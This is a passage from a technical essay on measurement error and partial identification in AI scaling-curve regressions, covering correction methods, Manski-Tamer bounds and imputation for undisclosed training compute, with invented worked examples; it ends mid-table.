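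Errors in compute estimates can be classical or Berkson. If an outsider knows the number of chips and the training time, and assumes 40% utilisation because that is the average for large runs, the actual rates scatter around 40%, which is Berkson error. If the outsider instead relies on an unreliable leaked chip count, the estimate scatters around the truth, which is classical error. An outsider who doubts the leak may move the estimate towards what is typical for a model of that date, which makes the error closer to Berkson error.

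Epoch AI describes its intervals as ranges around the recorded value, which sounds like Berkson error. If so, the attenuation table doesn't apply, and an analyst who divided an accurate slope of 10 by 0.4 would wrongly raise it to 25. But many of the underlying calculations treat uncertain inputs as exact, which can introduce classical error, so the database probably contains both types. The spread of the estimates gives a rough indication of which type dominates, because classical error makes recorded compute vary more than true compute, while Berkson error makes it vary less.

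### Estimates that are too high or too low on average

If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the logarithms all shift by the same amount, so the fitted line moves sideways and its slope doesn't change. In a simulated example in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), an error of this kind left the fitted slope at 0.49, the same as with error-free data.

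A constant bias leaves the slope unchanged only if it applies to every model. Suppose that open models with published figures average $10^{24.5}$ FLOP and closed ones $10^{25.5}$, and that outsiders overestimate only the closed ones, by a factor of four. The gap between the groups then appears to be 1.6 powers of ten instead of 1, and a slope of 10 between them falls to 6.2. This is a realistic worry because Kaplan has said that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

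The bias can also grow with the size of the run. In Keogh and White's more general error model, the recorded value is

$$W = \psi + \theta X + U$$

where $\psi$ is a constant shift and $\theta$ is the change in the estimate for each unit of true log compute. Without random error, the fitted slope is $k/\theta$. A value of 2 for $\theta$ could arise when an outsider knows only the parameter counts and assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter. If developers had really trained all the models on the same amount of data, a model ten times larger would have used ten times the compute. The outsider would estimate a hundred times, and the fitted slope would be half the true one.

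A bias that grows with release date mostly affects the time trend, lowering it where random error would raise it. If the invented case had no random error but its compute estimates drifted upwards by a factor of two each year, recorded compute would grow ninefold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The compute slope would still be 10, but the time trend would fall from 6 points a year to 3, because the fit would attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to growth in compute that never happened.

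Continuing both recorded trends still gives the right total of 12.5 points a year. But a forecaster who replaced the ninefold growth with the true 4.5-fold figure, perhaps taken from data on chip sales, would predict only 9.5 points, because the slope and time trend were estimated from the biased figures.

### Errors shared by one developer's models

An outsider who misjudges how efficiently OpenAI uses its chips will make the same mistake for every OpenAI model. A dataset of twenty models from four developers may then contain little more than four independent errors. Stram and colleagues studied this problem in research on radiation from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, where uncertainty about the total release of radioactive iodine affected every participant's estimated dose. They found that ignoring shared error makes confidence intervals too narrow, although a test of whether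 the dose has any effect remains valid.

The regression can give each developer its own intercept, so that it compares models only with others from the same company. An error shared by all of a developer's compute estimates then shifts that developer's intercept and not the slope. If outsiders overestimate a developer's compute by a factor of four, the developer looks a quarter as efficient as it is. Separate intercepts also remove real differences in compute between developers, and Hausman warns that they often make attenuation worse.

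Giving each developer a separate intercept reduces the distortion only if enough of the error in compute is shared among that developer's models. Suppose that true compute has a variance of 0.25 at a given date, of which 0.10 is within developers, and that the error has a variance of 0.37. Without separate intercepts, the fitted slope is 40% of the true slope. With them, it is 59% if 0.30 of the error variance is shared, and 21% if none is.

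Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a regression of this kind to 809 models. They regressed the log-odds of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, on compute, developer and three release periods. Most of the models are open, but for 16 the compute figures rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. In the full sample, the log-odds rose by 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute. Among the major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half, but the gain from the first release period to the last was greater in the larger half, at 0.80 compared with 0.26.

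Random error would produce the lower compute slope and higher time trend seen among the models with the worst data, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Assuming that all 16 estimated models are among the 61 in the larger half and that their errors are in the "speculative" class, error alone would reduce the slope from 1.10 to 0.47 only if true compute had a spread of just 0.4 powers of ten after allowing for date and developer. That seems narrow for a group whose largest run supposedly used thousands of times more compute than Llama 2 70B. Returns to compute may really be lower for large models on this test.

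That largest run is GPT-4.5, which the paper puts at $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's listed figure and seven times the highest hardware estimate. It is also slightly more than the $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP that OpenAI's entire 2024 spending on research and development compute would have bought at the price and utilisation assumed earlier. The figure strongly affects one of the paper's results. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose by 2.5 units of log-odds, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 units to scale, partly offset by GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency. If GPT-4.5 instead used $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the middle of the hardware range, scale would contribute 2.0 units at the same slope and most of the inefficiency would disappear.

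Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and still found that scale was the main source of progress at the frontier. This supports the general finding, but the rerun excludes GPT-4.5.

### Compute inferred from the scores

Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores cause a different kind of distortion, because the error depends on the variable that the regression is supposed to explain. In simplified form, the estimator reads a reference curve with intercept $a_0$ and slope $k_0$ backwards:

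$$W = \frac{C - a_0}{k_0}$$

This rearranges to $C = a_0 + k_0 W$, so every imputed model lies exactly on the reference curve, whatever its true compute. If an analyst adds twenty such models to a regression, the slope moves towards $k_0$ and the confidence interval shrinks, although the new points contain no information about the relationship. In practice the points would scatter a little, because Epoch AI takes the median over several benchmarks and the analyst may use a different index.

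The effect on the time trend is more serious. In the invented example, scores rise by 12.5 points a year. If compute is imputed from scores using a fixed curve with a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, this rise becomes 1.25 powers of ten, so imputed compute grows 18-fold a year when true compute grows 4.5-fold. A regression on these values gives a compute slope of 10 and a time trend of zero. That would imply that progress stops if compute stops growing, whereas random error made the forecast for that scenario too optimistic. The two errors could partly cancel if imputed models were added to a sample with noisy hardware estimates, but only by luck.

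The usual corrections don't fix this because they assume non-differential error, meaning that once the true compute is known, the error in the estimate is unrelated to the score. Stram and colleagues caution that standard methods tend to fail when this assumption is false. Removing the imputed values is safer, and users of Epoch AI's database can filter them out with the "Training compute estimation method" field.

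Some entries are only partly imputed. Epoch AI combined benchmark evidence with hardware details for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and did something similar for Mistral Large 2. An analyst who wants a sample without imputed values has to read the notes for each model that strongly influences the fit.

### Correcting the slope

Statisticians can correct attenuation in several ways if they know enough about the error. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), the design for a comparison study, lists regression calibration, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), Bayesian models and multiple imputation as accepted and well researched. Deming regression is an older method for straight lines. All of these methods recover the slope, but not the true compute of any particular model. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes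 that the corrected estimate is more variable than the uncorrected one.

The invented case shows how they work. Once the time trend is removed from both variables, recorded log compute has a variance of 0.62, of which 0.25 comes from the true values and 0.37 from the error. Its covariance with the score is 2.5. The scores have a variance of 45, of which 25 comes from compute and 20 from everything else. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 2.5 ÷ 0.62, or about 4.

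#### Deming regression

Ordinary regression minimises the vertical distances between the points and the line, as if only the scores could be off. Deming regression allows for horizontal distances too. The analyst first chooses $\delta$, the variance of the vertical scatter divided by the variance of the error in compute, and then calculates

$$\hat k = \frac{s_{CC} - \delta s_{WW} + \sqrt{(s_{CC} - \delta s_{WW})^2 + 4\delta s_{CW}^2}}{2 s_{CW}}$$

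where $s_{WW}$ and $s_{CC}$ are the variances of recorded compute and the score, and $s_{CW}$ is their covariance. With the correct ratio of 20 ÷ 0.37 = 54, the formula gives 10.

The method needs only the ratio of the two variances, but that ratio is easy to get wrong. Vertical scatter includes both noise in the capability index and real differences between models, because some developers get more out of the same compute. If an analyst counted only the index noise, which has a variance of 4 in this example, $\delta$ would be 11 and the fitted slope would be 16. Forecasters are more likely to underestimate the ratio in this way than to overestimate it, because capability indices have published error bars and differences in efficiency do not.

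#### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each compute estimate with the expected true value, given the estimate and the release date.

1. Fit a line to recorded log compute against release date. This gives the typical value $m(t)$ for each date.
2. Subtract the error variance from the variance of the estimates around that line to find the share that is genuine: $\lambda = (0.62 - 0.37)/0.62 = 0.40$.
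3. Move each estimate towards the line: $\hat X = m(t) + \lambda\,(W - m(t))$. If the typical model of a given date used $10^{25.5}$ FLOP, an estimate of $10^{26.5}$ becomes $10^{25.9}$.
4. Regress the scores on $\hat X$ and release date.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to get a confidence interval, because $\lambda$ is itself uncertain.

The fourth step gives a compute slope of 10 and a time trend of 6. The method works because it turns classical error into Berkson error. Keogh and White stress that the calibration has to include the other variables in the regression, which here means release date. If the estimates differ in quality, each can have its own $\lambda$, with published figures left unchanged.

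The analyst needs to know the error variance, and the corrected slope is sensitive to it. In this example, the corrected slope would be 7.8 if the 90% range spanned a factor of 8 instead of 10, and 13 if it spanned a factor of 12. A factor of 20 can't be right, because it would imply more error than the total variation in the data.

Medical researchers often estimate the error variance by measuring the same person twice. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (Bartlett and Keogh, 2016) describes a version that needs a second measurement for only some of the subjects. The equivalent here would be two independent estimates of the same model's compute, such as one from chips and training time and one from parameters and tokens. Estimates from two websites that rely on the same leak wouldn't work, because their shared error would make both look more accurate than they are.

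*Measured or Real?* (2026), which deals with noisy measurements computed from trained AI models, recommends a cautious approach: correct a correlation only if the reliability (the share of the variance that is not noise) is clearly above zero, and then divide by the upper end of its confidence interval. Applying this rule to a slope, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.6 for the reliability $\lambda$, would turn the fitted 4 into a lower bound of about 6.7.

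#### SIMEX

In SIMEX, the analyst adds random error to the compute estimates to measure how the slope changes. The added error has a variance of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the existing error variance, and the analyst refits the regression about a hundred times at each level. In the invented case, the average slope falls from 4.0 to 3.1, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.8. The analyst then fits a curve through these five values and extrapolates it back to zero error.

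A quadratic curve, a common choice, gives 6.3 instead of 10 because it can't match how steep the true relationship is near zero error. Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness in simulations where the methods had correct information about the error variance. The median bias was −19% for SIMEX and 0.8% for regression calibration.

They also found that correction doesn't always improve accuracy in small samples. With 125 observations, the uncorrected estimate had a lower mean squared error (0.015) than SIMEX (0.019) or regression calibration (0.026), because its smaller variance outweighed its bias. A sample of frontier models may well have fewer than 125 observations. The comparison depends on how strong the attenuation is, and in that simulation it shrank the slope to 62.5% of its true value.

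SIMEX works with almost any regression the analyst can run on a computer, and the added error can differ between observations, as *Measurement errors in control risk regression* sets out. An analyst could add a lot of error to speculative estimates and none to published figures. But the method requires a known error variance, and according to *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018), its standard form assumes normally distributed errors.

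#### A Bayesian model

A Bayesian analysis treats each model's true compute as one more unknown to estimate. Following the structure that Bartlett and Keogh describe, it has three parts:

$$C_i \sim \text{Normal}(a + kX_i + g\,t_i,\ \sigma^2)$$

$$W_i \sim \text{Normal}(X_i,\ s_i^2)$$

$$X_i \sim \text{Normal}(m + h\,t_i,\ \tau^2)$$

The first line is the scaling curve, with scatter $\sigma$. The second describes the estimates, where $s_i$ could be 0.29, 0.61 or 0.91 depending on the confidence class. The third describes how true compute grows over time and how much it varies at a given date. After choosing priors, the analyst fits all three lines together, much as Epoch AI fits the ECI, and gets a credible interval for $k$.

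This approach takes more work but can use more of what outsiders know. A model with no compute estimate, such as o3, has no second line. An extra term for each developer can represent shared error, and a prior for $k$ can draw on the Llama families. If the estimates are best guesses with Berkson error, the analyst replaces the second and third lines with one in which $X_i$ scatters around $W_i$.

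Bartlett and Keogh compared the Bayesian approach with regression calibration on simulated data with 1,000 observations, a true slope of 1 and measurements in which half the variation was error. When the true values of all the explanatory variables together explained 90% of the variation in the outcome, the Bayesian estimates of the slope averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while those from regression calibration averaged 1.02 with a standard deviation of 0.16. When the true values explained only 10%, the Bayesian estimates were worse, averaging 1.17 against 1.04 for regression calibration. Bartlett and Keogh used vague priors and note that more informative priors for the variances could reduce this problem.

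The Bayesian model estimates the slope and the compute values together and keeps the uncertainty in both. A high score raises its estimate of an AI model's true compute, but the score might equally mean that the AI model was unusually efficient. Multiple imputation, which *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) relates to the other corrections, works similarly. It draws several random values for each AI model's true compute, given its score and everything else, and combines the results. The circular benchmark imputation that Epoch AI warns against may look similar, but it fills in a single value from a curve fitted beforehand.

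## Fitting when compute is known only within a range

The corrections for random error require a best guess of each model's compute and a typical size for the error. Outsiders have neither for many frontier models. They may know only that a run used between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with no good reason to favour any value in that range, or that it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Statisticians call a regressor of this kind interval-valued.

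An invented example has three models. Two have published compute figures of $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP and score 120 and 130 on a capability index. The third scores 145, and its compute is between $10^{25.5}$ and $10^{26.5}$ FLOP. If its true compute is at the bottom of that range, the least-squares line through the three points has a slope of 15.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. If it is at the top, the slope is 10.0, and nothing in the data favours either slope.

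### Shortcuts

Analysts often avoid the problem by leaving the third model out or by writing a single number in place of its range.

| Treatment of the third model | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 10.0 |
| Use the midpoint of the logarithms, $10^{26}$ | 12.5 |
| Use the midpoint in FLOP, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 11.2 |
| Use the lower bound as the value | 15.7 |

Using midpoints does not bias the slope if the true values average out to them, because the error is then of the Berkson type. Kaplan's remark that public estimates for Claude models are typically too high suggests that the true values don't, at least for one large developer. Laboratory scientists have the same problem when concentrations are too low to measure, and *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (Toloba, Langohr and Gómez Melis, 2026) cites earlier work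 showing that substituting an agreed value biases the results. Midpoints also make the fit look too certain, because the software treats them as measurements.

Using the lower bound as the value is worse, and it is easy to do by accident. Statistical packages drop missing values by default, but Ashner and Garcia (2023), in *Exploring the validity of the complete case analysis for regression models*, warn that this works only if the analyst has coded the value as missing instead of entering the bound. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has five language models that it could place only above 10²⁵ FLOP: o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entering 10²⁵ for all five would give some of the best models of the time the same compute as Inflection-2, a much weaker model from 2023.

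### When leaving models out is harmless

Complete-case analysis leaves out every model without a compute figure. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) report in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* that it gives an unbiased slope as long as the chance that a case is complete does not depend on the outcome, given the explanatory variables. For a scaling curve, this means that among models with the same compute and release date, those with published figures must not score systematically higher or lower than the rest.

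So the slope can stay unbiased even when developers withhold compute figures because they are large. *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* (Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a health survey that asks about alcohol. Heavy drinkers may be less willing to answer, but among people who drink the same amount, blood pressure probably doesn't affect who answers. If so, the data from those who did answer still show the right relationship between drinking and blood pressure.

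A hypothetical example with six models shows how much the reason for secrecy matters. Two developers each train three models, using 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The ordinary developer's models score 115, 125 and 135, and the efficient developer's score 125, 135 and 145. The true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| What developers withhold | Slope from the remaining models |
|---|---|
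| All runs above $10^{25.5}$ FLOP | 10.0 |
| All of the efficient developer's models | 10.0 |
| The efficient developer's run above $10^{25.5}$ FLOP | 7.9 |
| All models that score above 130 | 5.0 |

In the second row the slope is right but the line is too low, because it describes only the ordinary developer. Ashner and Garcia write that in a linear model with an intercept, only the intercept is biased when the condition fails. That is true if the withheld models beat the curve by the same amount at every level of compute, as in the second row, but it is not true in the last two rows. Hughes and colleagues' rule that the slope is biased in general is safer to follow.

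The third row is probably closest to what has happened. OpenAI published figures for GPT-3 but stopped as its models grew. If the companies that stopped publishing also had the best methods, a slope fitted to the remaining models is too low.

No statistical test can determine which row applies, because checking the condition requires the missing compute figures. Bartlett and colleagues say that analysts generally have to rely on what they know about why the figures are missing, and Ashner and Garcia agree.

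Leaving out models with undisclosed compute loses relatively little information about the compute slope. Hughes and colleagues note that when only one explanatory variable has missing values, the incomplete cases carry very little information about that variable's effect, though they can help estimate the effects of the others. For example, a model with a known score and date but no compute figure helps to show how scores rise over time. Leaving out undisclosed models is a more serious problem at the frontier, because a forecaster wouldn't notice if the slope changed there.

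### Manski and Tamer's bounds

Economists have long worked with ranges, since surveys often ask people which bracket their income or wealth falls into. Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, worked out what such data can show without any assumption about where the true values lie inside the brackets. They make three other assumptions, given here for compute:

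- **Interval:** each model's true log compute $X$ lies between its bounds, $x_L$ and $x_U$.
- **Monotonicity:** the average score never falls as compute rises.
- **Mean independence:** among models with the same true compute, the average score is the same whatever their bounds are.

Consider all models that share the same bounds. Their average score is a weighted average of the curve's height between $x_L$ and $x_U$. Since the curve never falls, that average is at least the height at $x_L$ and at most the height at $x_U$. Each group of models therefore sets a minimum for the curve everywhere above its range and a maximum everywhere below it. Combining all the groups gives

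$$\max_{x_U \le x} \text{E}[C \mid x_L, x_U] \;\le\; \text{E}[C \mid X = x] \;\le\; \min_{x_L \ge x} \text{E}[C \mid x_L, x_U]$$

Suppose there are three groups of models, ignoring release dates for now:

| Group | Range of log compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23.8 to 24.2 | 120 |
| B | 24.8 to 25.2 | 130 |
| C | 25.5 to 26.5 | 145 |

A model with $10^{25.3}$ FLOP should on average score at least 130, because all of group B used less compute, and at most 145, because all of group C used more. At $10^{27}$ FLOP, the minimum is 145 and there is no maximum, because no group lies wholly above that point. These bounds therefore stop being useful at the higher levels of compute to which forecasters extrapolate.

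#### Adding a straight line

The bounds become more useful if the analyst also assumes that the curve is a straight line, as scaling curves usually do. Each group then has to satisfy

$$a + k\,x_L \;\le\; \text{average score} \;\le\; a + k\,x_U$$

For any two groups, the slope is at least the gap in their scores divided by the largest possible gap in log compute, and at most the gap in their scores divided by the smallest possible gap in log compute.

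| Pair | Gap in score | Possible gap in log compute | Slopes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 7.1 to 16.7 |
| B and C | 15 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 8.8 to 50 |
| A and C | 25 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 9.3 to 19.2 |

Only slopes from 9.3 to 16.7 satisfy all three pairs. The slope is partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions limit it to a range but don't determine a single value. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, argues against the view that an analyst either identifies a quantity exactly or learns nothing about it.

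If release date is also in the regression, the term $g\,t$ appears on both sides of the inequality and the analyst can no longer work pair by pair. But the conditions are still linear in $a$, $k$ and $g$, so ordinary linear-programming software can find the smallest and largest $k$ that satisfy them, and can also bound a forecast directly. In the three-group example without dates, the average score at $10^{27}$ FLOP must be between 150 and 167.

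Real averages are noisy, so sometimes no line satisfies every condition. The analyst then keeps the lines that violate the conditions least, along with those that do nearly as well. A large violation means that an assumption is false. For instance, if group C had averaged 160, no slope would have fitted all three pairs.

Two groups of models limit how steep the line can be only if their compute ranges do not overlap. For two models in Epoch AI's "likely" class, whose ranges extend a factor of 10 either way, the estimates must be more than 100-fold apart. Most frontier models released in the same year are much closer than that, so comparing them does little to constrain the slope, and most of the constraint has to come from including older and smaller models.

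The interval assumption also requires every true value to lie within its range. Epoch AI's classes are 90% ranges, so about one in ten true values should lie outside them, and a single wrong range can rule out the true slope. Using 99% ranges would reduce this risk, but the "likely" class would then extend a factor of about 37 in each direction.

#### Using fewer assumptions

The range of 10.0 to 15.7 in the three-model example comes from fitting a line for every possible value of the missing compute figure, and it relies on the interval assumption alone. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the general version, in which both the outcome and the explanatory variable may be known only as intervals. With many models, the extreme slopes can occur when some values are inside their ranges, so trying only the end points can miss them.

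Using fewer assumptions gives a weaker conclusion. The range contains the slope of the line that best fits those three models, but that line may be steep because the third developer had better algorithms. With algorithms held fixed, the compute slope could still be 10 or lower.

### Why mean independence is doubtful

Mean independence requires that secrecy not help predict a model's score once its compute and release date are accounted for. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* warns that this assumption may fail if whatever determines the intervals is related to the outcome.

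Models whose compute is known only within a wide range may well score higher than models with published figures and the same compute. IT之家 reports that labs generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic, which had done so itself, considers its training unusually efficient. A company with better algorithms has more reason to keep its compute secret, because a compute figure next to a strong benchmark score would show competitors how much they could gain from better methods.

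Some of the bounds also depend on scores. Epoch AI put GPT-4.1 above 10²⁵ FLOP partly because it performed better than GPT-4.5, and put Google's video model Veo 2 above that threshold partly because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen. These lower bounds are based partly on high scores, so they do carry information about the scores. An analyst using the Manski–Tamer method should leave out such bounds and keep those based on hardware, cost or size.

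If mean independence holds, the models with exact figures already lie on the right curve on average, so leaving out the undisclosed models is harmless. In the three-group example, exact figures of $10^{24}$ for group A and $10^{25}$ for group B would fix the slope at 10, and group C would only provide a check. The bounds are most useful when few models have exact figures.

We can weaken the assumption by letting the undisclosed models score up to $M$ points higher than other models with the same compute. Suppose only group C comes from secretive developers.

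| Largest advantage allowed for group C | Slopes allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.3 to 16.7 |
| 3 points | 8.1 to 16.7 |
| 5 points | 7.4 to 16.7 |
| 6 points or more | 7.1 to 16.7 |

Once the advantage can be six points, the range is the same as the one groups A and B give without group C. Six points is a modest difference between two developers' methods, less than a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. So in this example, a fairly mild doubt about mean independence is enough to stop the strongest models from helping to measure the slope.

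For values that are missing altogether, Aucejo, Bugni and Hotz (2017) dropped the assumption completely. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* reports that the exact set of possible answers is then usually too complex to compute, and that their paper gives wider bounds that are easier to compute and still informative.

### Adding a distribution inside the range

To get a single slope, an analyst has to specify how likely different values within each range are. The analyst can do this with a likelihood or with random draws.

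#### A likelihood that covers the whole range

For a model with a published compute figure, the likelihood is the probability of its score on a candidate line. For a model with a range, the analyst averages that probability over the range:

$$L = \prod_i \int_{x_{L,i}}^{x_{U,i}} f(C_i \mid x, t_i)\, dW(x)$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the score for a given compute and date, and $W$ is the distribution of log compute across models. The best line maximizes $L$.

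In the three-model example, suppose that scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points and that, before fitting, all values of log compute in the third model's range are equally likely. The most likely slope is then 11.8. Giving the lower half of the range three times as much weight as the upper half raises the slope to 12.7. With equal weights but a standard deviation of only 2 points, the slope is about 11, because the line has to pass closer to the two models with exact figures. Each of these single answers looks more precise than the original range only because of the added assumptions.

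Toloba and colleagues estimate the weights instead of choosing them by hand. Their method cuts the compute axis at every lower and upper bound in the data and estimates the weight of each piece. If a model has an exact compute figure, the method places the model's weight at that value. If the model has a range, the method divides the weight among the pieces inside that range, giving more to those that fit the model's score well. It then refits the line with these weights, recalculates the weights with the new line, and repeats until neither changes.

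They tested it on simulated samples of 100, 300 and 500 observations, with ranges that were on average a quarter, a half or three-quarters as wide as the mean of the hidden variable. Bias in the slope was negligible with 300 or 500 observations. With 100 observations and the widest ranges, the bias reached 14% in one type of regression. In most cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

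The method needs a somewhat stronger form of mean independence, and it assumes that a range shows only that the true value is inside it. Toloba and colleagues also assume that the interval-valued variable is unrelated to the other explanatory variables, which is false for scaling curves because compute has grown with release date. They outline an extension that would handle this. For scaling curves, it would require estimating how far each model's compute is above or below what is typical for its release date.

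#### Multiple imputation

For undisclosed models, multiple imputation has four steps:

1. Use the models with published figures to predict log compute from score and date, including the scatter around the prediction.
2. Draw a value for each undisclosed model from its predicted distribution, rejecting any draw outside its range.
3. Fit the scaling curve to the completed data.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and average the slopes. The standard error combines the usual sampling error with the variation between the repeated fits.

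Suppose three draws for the third model in the example are $10^{25.7}$, $10^{26.1}$ and $10^{26.4}$ FLOP. The resulting slopes are 14.4, 11.9 and 10.4, which average 12.2. An analyst would use many more draws, but even three show the uncertainty in the slope, which a single fit at the midpoint would not.

Standard software assumes that values are "missing at random", which here means that disclosed and undisclosed models with the same score and date used similar amounts of compute. The condition for leaving models out is different because it is about the scores of models with the same compute. Either condition can hold while the other fails, as the six invented models show. The last column assumes many copies of each model and no known ranges.

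| What developers withhold | Slope if left out | Slope with standard imputation |
|---|---|---|
| All runs above $10^{25.5}$ FLOP | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| All of the efficient developer's models | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The efficient developer's run above $10^{25.5}$ FLOP | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| All models that score above 130 | 5.0 | 11.6 |

In the first row, imputation makes the result worse. The disclosed models all used 10²⁵ FLOP or less, so the draws for the undisclosed ones are too low and the fitted line is too steep. Hughes and colleagues warn about this case, where a value's size affects whether it is missing. In the last row, secrecy depends only on the score, and imputation does much better than leaving models out. It still misses the true slope because it extrapolates to scores that no disclosed model reached.

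Even a rough range helps limit this kind of error. If the analyst knew that the withheld runs in the first row used more than $10^{25.5}$ FLOP, the method would reject most of the draws that caused the error.

Other versions allow for values that are not missing at random. The simplest adds a fixed shift to the imputed values. If an analyst thinks undisclosed models used half as much compute as disclosed ones with the same score and date, the shift is −0.3 powers of ten. In the three-model example, this moves a central draw of $10^{26}$ down to $10^{25.7}$ and raises the slope from 12.5 to 14.4. An upward shift of the same size gives a slope of 10.9. The analyst cannot estimate the right shift from the data, so has to justify a plausible set of shifts and report a slope for each.

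A more elaborate version models the chance that a developer discloses a figure, given the true figure. Bartlett and colleagues consider this unappealing because the analyst cannot fit that relationship directly without the true figures for undisclosed models. They propose modelling the chance of disclosure from the score and date, which are known for all models. This makes the slope from the complete cases more precise, but it relies on the same condition as leaving out the undisclosed models.

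### One-sided bounds and orderings

Some evidence gives only one end of a range. The effect on the three-model example depends on which end it is.

| What outsiders know about the third model's compute | Possible least-squares slopes |
|---|---|
| Between $10^{25.5}$ and $10^{26.5}$ | 10.0 to 15.7 |
| At least $10^{25.5}$ | just above 0 to 15.7 |
| At least $10^{25.5}$, and the developer could afford at most $10^{27.5}$ | 6.9 to 15.7 |
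| Between $10^{25.5}$ and $10^{26}$ | 12.5 to 15.7 |

If only a lower bound is known, the model's compute could be arbitrarily large and the fitted line almost flat. Even a loose upper limit, such as one based on the developer's total spending, therefore rules out many slopes. A likelihood cannot replace a missing upper limit because, as Toloba and colleagues point out, data of this kind contain no information about how values are distributed beyond the largest finite upper bound. Any estimate for that region comes from an assumption.

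Kaplan's upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP covers only "most" of the 2026 Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, in the thread started by backslashN, guessed that these include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on such guesses can apply the statement to the whole group, by trying different combinations of compute values and discarding any combination in which half or more of the models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

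Outsiders sometimes know that one model used more compute than another without knowing either figure. If the larger model is $j$ and the smaller one is $i$, two of the bounds may tighten:

$$x_{L,j} \to \max(x_{L,j},\, x_{L,i}) \qquad x_{U,i} \to \min(x_{U,i},\, x_{U,j})$$

Suppose the third model in the example used more compute than its predecessor, which used between $10^{25.8}$ and $10^{26.2}$ FLOP. The third model must then have used at least $10^{25.8}$, which narrows the possible slopes from 10.0–15.7 to 10.0–13.7. If the developer had published $10^{26}$ for the predecessor, the slope would be between 10.0 and 12.5. Knowing which of two models used more compute can help even when it changes neither model's range, because it rules out combinations in which the lower-compute model is near the top of its range and the higher-compute model is near the bottom.

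Claims that one model used more compute than another need their own evidence. Successors often use more compute than their predecessors, but Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Within one generation, a developer's size labels are a better guide. Epoch AI was almost certain that Claude Opus 4 used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Opus 4 is a larger model, and judged that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP because they are small. Its ordering of Inflection-2.5 and Inflection-2 has weaker support because it relies on performance, which better algorithms can also improve.

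### More models or more disclosure

A range of possible slopes can be wide because there are too few models or because outsiders know too little about their compute. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* describes intervals that allow for both. One type is designed to cover the whole range of possible values with a chosen probability.

In the three-group example, suppose the standard error at each end of the range is 2 points with 20 models and halves whenever the number of models quadruples. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors gives an interval that covers the whole range at least 90% of the time. The last column shows the result with the same standard errors if the developers in group C disclosed that they had all used 10²⁶ FLOP.

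| Number of models | Slopes with current ranges | Slopes if group C disclosed 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 to 20.0 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| 80 | 7.6 to 18.3 | 10.9 to 15.5 |
| 320 | 8.4 to 17.5 | 11.7 to 14.7 |
| unlimited | 9.3 to 16.7 | 12.5 to 13.9 |

With 20 models, disclosure by one group narrows the estimate almost as much as adding an unlimited number of models with the same ranges. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* explains that larger samples reduce sampling error but do not solve an identification problem, which requires better data. New models can narrow the limit in the bottom row only if their compute ranges are tighter or lie in more useful places. For frontier models, that usually depends on what developers publish.

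Developers could help without publishing exact figures. If those in group C said that every one of their models, not just "most" as in Kaplan's statement, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the range with unlimited models would narrow from 9.3–16.7 to 12.5–16.7.

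## Separating the effect of compute from better algorithms and data

Even with exact compute figures for every model, forecasters would have trouble separating the effect of compute from that of better algorithms and data. Developers have used more compute almost every year while also improving their algorithms and data, so few models show the effect of one change without the other.

Forecasts depend on what drove past gains. Todd thinks that if Anthropic used an unusually large increase in training compute for Claude Mythos Preview, it brought future capabilities forward and can't keep up the pace. If AI made Anthropic's researchers about three times as productive, the faster progress could continue.

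### Many splits fit the same trend

When compute grows by a steady $h$ powers of ten a year, the score rises by $kh + g$ a year. Ho and colleagues measured a frontier gain of 0.55 units a year. The table shows five ways to split that gain between compute ($kh$) and better algorithms and data ($g$), assuming that compute grew fivefold a year ($h = 0.7$).

| Compute slope ($k$, per tenfold) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms and data ($g$) | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
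|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 110-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 14-fold |
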